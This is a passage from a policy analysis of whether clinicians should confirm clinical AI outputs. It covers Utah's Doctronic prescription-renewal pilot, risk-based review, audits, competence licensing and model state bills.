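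### Developers and the extra click

A confirmation step gives a developer a record that a clinician made the decision. The developer only has to program the step once, while clinicians spend a few seconds on it in every case. A developer worried about lawsuits might therefore add the step even if it caught no errors, or choose it over the slower work of reducing false flags.

Developers assign decisions to clinicians through labels, disclaimers and licence terms such as HeartWise's. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, a 2025 review, notes that many language models include disclaimers or advice to consult a medical professional. It gives this as one reason why there is little precedent for holding the companies behind these models liable.

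It is harder to establish whether a developer requires confirmation because it fears liability. Regulators also reward designs that leave the decision to a clinician, and the developer may believe that a second check protects patients. The developer's measurements can help indicate its motive. If it wanted to prevent errors, it should have tested whether the step led clinicians to catch a larger share of them, and by how much. If it only counted how many users clicked "confirm", it has evidence to use in court but very little evidence about safety.

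The incentive should be weaker in the EU because, under the new Product Liability Directive, a clinician's carelessness does not reduce what a manufacturer owes a patient. Radiologists disagree about who will be held responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for a harmful AI outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

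In the experiments by Bernstein's team, the patient sued only the radiologist, so the results can't show whether a confirmation click would shift blame in court. Researchers could test this by adding the developer as a defendant, varying whether the radiologist had clicked "I have reviewed this result", and asking participants to divide the damages between the two defendants.

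## Whether confirmation should be required, permitted or waived

Many clinicians want a confirmation step for their patients' sake, though it can also protect a developer in court. The American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* reports that AMA delegates want AI to be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes a similar policy against AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, which began as a near-ban on clinical AI.

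Hospitals, technology companies and business groups opposed that bill or asked for changes. Utah has moved in the opposite direction from the bill, with a pilot that could eventually let software renew most prescriptions before a physician looks at them.

### What a clinician might add

A clinician may notice something the software can't. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, the physician and legal scholar Daniel Aaron gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash while renewing a prescription. A clinician would consider whether the drug had caused it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists also recalled some women because of symptoms they had reported, information the software didn't have.

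This is probably the best argument for confirmation, but it works only if the clinician has information the software lacks. A physician who reads a summary of the patient's chat with an AI will not learn about a rash the patient never mentioned. The argument therefore supports giving reviewers the patient's record, or a way to contact her, more than requiring their signature. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state's pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record, and compares that access with the information clinicians normally have when renewing prescriptions.

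Confirmation also gives the patient someone to hold responsible. Health care providers in most US states are liable if something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). But the provider who is easiest to sue may have had little chance of preventing the error, which is why Medical Protection calls such clinicians "liability sinks". A law could instead make the software company liable for its product's mistakes and require it to insure against them.

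*With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) quotes an article on Utah's pilot in which John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, called trust the foundation of medicine and argued that it depends on "meaningful oversight" of any AI that affects a patient's treatment. Opponents of mandatory confirmation can reply that telling patients about the AI and letting them ask for a doctor would respect their expectations at a lower cost. This would not satisfy patients who expect a doctor to look at every case, but a confirmation rule gives those patients false reassurance if the doctor approves cases without reading them.

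Doctors who stop making routine decisions may also become less able to take over when the software fails. The Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues provides some support for this worry, although its design does not rule out other explanations. However, confirming AI output is a poor way to practise working without AI, because the doctor usually sees the AI's answer first. Regular sessions with the software switched off, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend, would preserve skills more directly.

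### What confirmation costs

Clinicians may approve outputs without properly checking them. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. Christopher Myers and his colleagues think this checking is too much to ask of individual physicians, but they want hospitals to help with it, not abandon it. Supporters of confirmation can answer that better design would help, for example by making radiologists record their own finding first. However, that takes longer, which strengthens the objection about delay.

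Delay matters most when a patient needs treatment quickly or can't easily see a doctor. Utah residents may wait days or weeks for an appointment to renew a routine prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, while an AI system can renew it almost instantly. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's Department of Commerce, argues that automation could lower costs and leave clinicians more time for complex cases. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, treats clinician shortages and long waits as present harms, and delaying a solution as a choice to maintain them.

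But confirmation removes only part of this benefit. A patient can still use the software at midnight and have a physician approve the renewal in the morning, without an appointment. Most people who need blood pressure tablets can wait that long. Requiring confirmation would do more damage if the state had too few reviewers, or if physicians had to see each patient again before approving a renewal.

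Confirmation can also make decisions worse if the software is accurate enough that even a careful clinician adds more errors than she removes. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, the company in Utah's pilot, has called its AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The evidence Doctronic gave the state does not show this. The company reported that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Because the physicians' plans were the standard, every disagreement counted against the software, so no result could have shown that it was better than the physicians. The company also reviewed the cases itself, and treating urgent care patients is a different task from renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions.

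AB 1979's opponents wanted a distinction between AI that informs decisions and AI that replaces them. This distinction is useful but hard to apply, because software that only offers information can still strongly influence what a clinician does.

### Utah's Doctronic pilot

Under a 2024 law, Utah can temporarily waive particular rules to let companies test AI under state supervision. Doctronic's pilot covers about 190 commonly prescribed drugs, including blood pressure, diabetes and thyroid medicines, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's summary, *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*. It excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injectables. The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new one, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

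A patient first verifies that she is in Utah. The software then reviews her prescription history and asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and whether the medicine is still working. Doctronic initially charged $4 per renewal. The patient must still see a physician at regular intervals, in person or by video.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases:

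- In Phase One, a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
- In Phase Two, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the software has issued it.
- In Phase Three, the software renews prescriptions and clinicians check a random sample.

In every phase, the software must pass a case to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

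Becker's Hospital Review reports that physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software would handle that class autonomously. The state's letter contains no such number and makes each new phase depend on demonstrated safety.

Two hundred and fifty cases are enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. If physicians found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. An error that affected one renewal in 1,000 would have a 78% chance of not appearing among the 250.

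### Results after five months

The state released five months of results, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports as percentages. The table shows them as numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Physician's view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as laboratory results | 65 |
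| Pass to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Considered this overcautious | 87 |

Without confirmation, for every 1,000 requests, the software would have issued 65 renewals for which a physician wanted more information. These renewals would not necessarily have harmed patients. In an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that disagreements in the first months carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk", and that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

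The agreement rate also doesn't show how often the software was right. Physicians judged the renewals using information the AI had gathered, so both could miss the same problem. The physicians may have been too ready to agree with the software, or too cautious. A better test would have an independent physician interview a sample of patients without seeing the AI's recommendation.

Outside testers hired to attack the system found potential vulnerabilities, according to the same update. The state considered harm to typical users unlikely and noted that hard stops prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, since it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

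### Who answers for a wrong renewal

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) told the state in a letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. TechTarget quotes their argument that renewals require "reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses and look for side effects and interactions.

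The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was reviewing every decision. This is a good answer for Phase One but not for Phases Two and Three, in which software acts before a physician has approved anything. The state was defending the pilot by citing mandatory confirmation, though the pilot is designed to test whether that confirmation is necessary. That is reasonable for an experiment, but the state will need to answer the board's objection separately before each new phase.

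Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review, which does not name the insurer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves injured patients' existing legal remedies and requires the company to protect the state agencies involved from claims. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors, TechTarget reports. A patient may be able to sue without knowing whether a court would treat the company as a doctor, a manufacturer or something else.

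Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted product with less scrutiny than it faced at first. The agreement lets the office's director approve changes to the company's plan in writing, after consulting the licensing division. It lasts 12 months, so it should expire around the start of 2027 unless the office and the company extend it. Either can end it at any time.

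The FDA has so far left the matter to Utah. It at first declined to comment, saying the programme was outside its purview, and by July had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Confirmation above a risk threshold

A regulator could require confirmation only when a wrong output might cause serious harm or the software would act with little supervision. The FDA's two axes, activity and consequence, could help it decide which outputs qualify. For example, a change of insulin dose would need a clinician's approval, but an estimate of future heart risk would not.

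The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using both axes but warns against abrupt cutoffs between categories. If a small difference in how a company describes its product greatly changes which rules apply, the company has an incentive to design the product to fall under the looser rules. For example, it could present an insulin change as three options, one obviously the best, to avoid a rule on software that recommends a single action.

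The Chamber also wants the FDA to consider whether a person reviews the output before it reaches the patient, and how qualified that person is. This makes sense for estimating a product's overall risk, but using it to decide which products need a reviewer would be circular. Software would be rated safer because a clinician checks it, and could then fall below the threshold at which checking is compulsory. When deciding whether to require review, a regulator should therefore rate the product's risk as if nobody were reviewing its output.

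Another weakness of risk thresholds is that they require confirmation of the outputs that could do the most harm, which are not necessarily the ones clinicians are best at checking. An emergency doctor may have only a minute to check a stroke treatment order, while a GP could spend 10 minutes on a cholesterol prescription.

### Review of uncertain cases

Software can also select which cases a clinician sees. Doctronic's AI passed 28% of requests to a physician. If only those requests needed review, physicians would not have to handle the other 72%.

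The pilot's results allow a rough test of this scheme. Per 1,000 requests, physicians thought that 258 needed either a physician or more information. The software had referred 193 of these but recommended renewal for the other 65 (25%), which would have gone straight to the pharmacy under this scheme.

Selective review could make physicians more attentive. They would judge that 69% of the cases they received needed a physician, compared with about 26% if they reviewed every request. But they would never see the cases in which the software was confident but wrong. Making the software more cautious would catch some of these cases, but it would also add to the 87 unnecessary referrals. For now, Utah's AI office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

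Oxipit's ChestLink applies the same idea to chest X-rays, but only when its confidence is very high, so radiologists still read most of them. A hospital that wants larger savings has to let the software handle cases where its confidence is lower.

### Audit of a sample

In an audit, clinicians check a random sample of outputs after the outputs have taken effect. Because they check fewer cases, they can check each one properly. A physician who has 500 minutes a month could spend 30 seconds on each of 1,000 renewals or 10 minutes on each of 50. In 10 minutes she could open the patient's record and perhaps phone the patient.

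Fifty cases may be too few, however. If 1% of renewals are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including a wrong one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Screening mammograms would need a much larger sample. In MASAI, radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,000 examinations with a risk score of 1 to 7, so an audit of 1,000 such examinations would have an 18% chance of including a cancer.

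An audit protects future patients better than the ones whose cases it covers. It can reveal that an update has made the software worse, but by then patients have taken the wrong drug. Utah's Phase Two reduces this problem by having clinicians check every renewal soon after the software issues it, so they could still warn a patient before she had taken many tablets. An audit also needs a consequence, such as a return to full confirmation if errors exceed a set rate.

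### Licensing AI by tested competence

Doctors don't have someone confirm each of their decisions, because they have passed examinations and worked under supervision. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel have proposed licensing AI by tested competence. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues made a similar proposal in JAMA Internal Medicine. Their "road to licensure" would include rigorous training before release, according to Awesome Capital's blog post *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026).

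The FDA is considering something similar for generative AI devices. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) cites the agency's observation that clinicians undergo structured assessments of their knowledge and reasoning rather than "exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter". The proposed assessment for AI would combine non-clinical benchmarking with "clinical confirmation", according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Here, "clinical confirmation" means evaluating the device, not having a clinician approve each output.

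Software that passes an examination on heart disease may still lack abilities that examiners can usually take for granted in a doctor, such as noticing that a patient looks frightened or has misunderstood a question. The Chamber of Commerce therefore prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to involve a doctor, to broad claims of "competency".

Software can also change overnight, for example when another company updates the foundation model (a general-purpose AI model) that a product depends on. A licensing body would have to decide which updates require a new examination. According to the National Law Review, the FDA may want manufacturers to monitor the foundation model too. Mondaq reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if monitoring afterwards is stronger. This would bring products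 to patients sooner but make prompt monitoring and withdrawal essential.

According to Mondaq's analysis, competence licensing would almost certainly require new legislation. Some doctors oppose the idea altogether. The American Medical Association's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal submitted in March, called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

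### Two model bills for licensing AI

The Cicero Institute has written the kind of law that this resolution was meant to prevent. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which produces model laws for state legislators, posted a *Clinical AI Services Act* that defines terms, the advisory board and licence categories in nearly the same words as Cicero's text. The two differ mainly in status. Cicero offers its text to any legislature, while ALEC's is a member's draft that becomes official policy only if legislators on its board approve it.

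Both bills define supervised autonomous AI as AI that may carry out a clinical action, diagnosis or treatment plan under a licensed human provider "who retains intervening ability". Fully autonomous AI may diagnose, treat, triage or prescribe without human supervision of each case.

The first definition doesn't expressly require the provider to approve anything before the software acts. A physician who could stop a renewal but never looked at it would arguably still be supervising. California's AB 1979 similarly ended up protecting a provider's ability to exercise judgment without requiring her to use it. A "supervised" system under these bills could therefore be autonomous in practice.

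Fully autonomous AI always needs a licence, while purely informational AI never does. Supervised AI needs one unless it deals only with prevention and issues no orders for drugs, tests or devices. Advisory AI needs one only if people rely on it in place of their own judgment in critical or time-sensitive conditions.

Under Cicero's bill, a new licence is normally provisional for at least two years. The state official in charge may, but does not have to, require physicians to confirm a set number of cases before loosening supervision, much as in Utah. To get a full licence, the service must perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider in the same specialty.

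Other provisions make it easier to enter the market than to restrict it. A new rule that materially limits what licensed AI may do needs votes from six of the nine board members, so any four can block it. If the official doesn't decide on an application within 90 days, or 120 in some cases, the company gets a temporary licence after swearing that it meets the requirements. An understaffed office could therefore license software it had not finished assessing. Cicero defends the voting rule as a way to stop established professions from protecting their own business.

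#### Insurance and compensation

Cicero's bill requires malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, for example $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total. The company must also post a bond of at least $50,000 and stay insured long enough to cover claims patients bring after it closes.

These sums may suit a single doctor better than software. A doctor who misunderstands a drug interaction may injure a few patients before someone notices, while software could repeat the same error with thousands. Three claims of $1 million each would exhaust the example policy. But the bill directs the state to consider the number of patients, so officials could demand much higher cover.

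During the provisional period, the bill also caps damages for harm such as pain and suffering if the company has substantially complied with the rules. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence, reckless disregard or wilful misconduct. A patient injured by an ordinary software error while the service is being tested might therefore not be fully compensated. The bill requires the company to tell patients about the possible limit before a fully autonomous service treats them, but a patient with no doctor nearby may have little choice but to accept it.

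Both bills treat clinical AI as a professional service that states may license rather than as a federally regulated device. Cicero's bill does not authorise anything that federal law expressly prohibits. A company could therefore hold a state licence and still need the FDA's permission for the same software.

### How medical, patient and industry groups answered the FDA

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments on its August paper from patients, health care providers, device companies and others. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. The Chamber of Commerce also wants risk-based oversight.

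The AMA and the Chamber seem to differ over when a physician has to be involved. The AMA considers physician oversight essential whenever AI is used in patient care. The Chamber asks the FDA not to presume that software is riskier because patients use it directly. The Chamber contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication, and argues that the only thing that matters is how the output actually leads to treatment.

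The Chamber also wants examples of when "shadow-mode" testing would count as evidence. In these tests, the software produces outputs on real cases but nobody acts on them. Such testing would be well suited to deciding whether confirmation is needed, because researchers could compare the software alone with clinicians working alone, without exposing patients to the software's errors.

The industry has not always agreed that generative AI needs a new framework. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that the device makers' association AdvaMed argued the FDA already had enough power, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its review pathways. Before the October deadline, Sharif Vakili, the head of UpDoc, told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face either a patchwork of rules or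 a reaction to bad actors.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Such a centre could compare the AI's outputs with its patients' outcomes. But it would be judging its own product, so outside audits would still be useful.

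### A renewal, a mammogram and a stroke treatment order

A clinician who discovers a wrong prescription renewal the next day can often still call the patient. A cancer missed on a mammogram may go unnoticed until the next screening. If software orders a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke patient who has a brain bleed, a clinician who discovers the mistake afterwards may be too late to save her. Waiting too long for confirmation can also harm a stroke patient who needs the drug.

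The table applies each scheme to these cases. The entries for the model bills assume that a screening mammogram counts as preventive care. Read literally, the bills would then require a licence for supervised AI that renews thyroid tablets, but not for supervised AI that reads mammograms without ordering anything. FDA device rules could still apply to both.

| Scheme | Prescription renewal | Screening mammogram | Stroke treatment order |
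|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of every output | Physician approves each renewal before the pharmacy gets it | Radiologist reads every examination and decides on recall | Doctor checks the scan and the patient before anyone gives the drug |
| Confirmation above a risk threshold | Waived for low-risk drugs, required for drugs such as blood thinners | Probably required, because a missed cancer can be fatal | Required, with a very short time limit |
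| Review of uncertain cases | Software renews clear cases and passes on the rest | Software clears the lowest-risk examinations and radiologists read the rest | Poor fit, because a confident error could kill before review |
| Audit of a sample | Workable, if clinicians can reach patients quickly | Needs a very large sample and follow-up of later cancers | Can improve the software but comes too late for the patient |
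| Competence licence | Tests on interactions, side effects and when to involve a physician | Tests on a large screening population, including cancers found later | Tests on bleeds, time limits and reasons to withhold the drug |
| Model bills, supervised AI | Licence required | No licence if it issues no orders | Licence required |
| Model bills, fully autonomous AI | Licence required | Licence required | Licence required |
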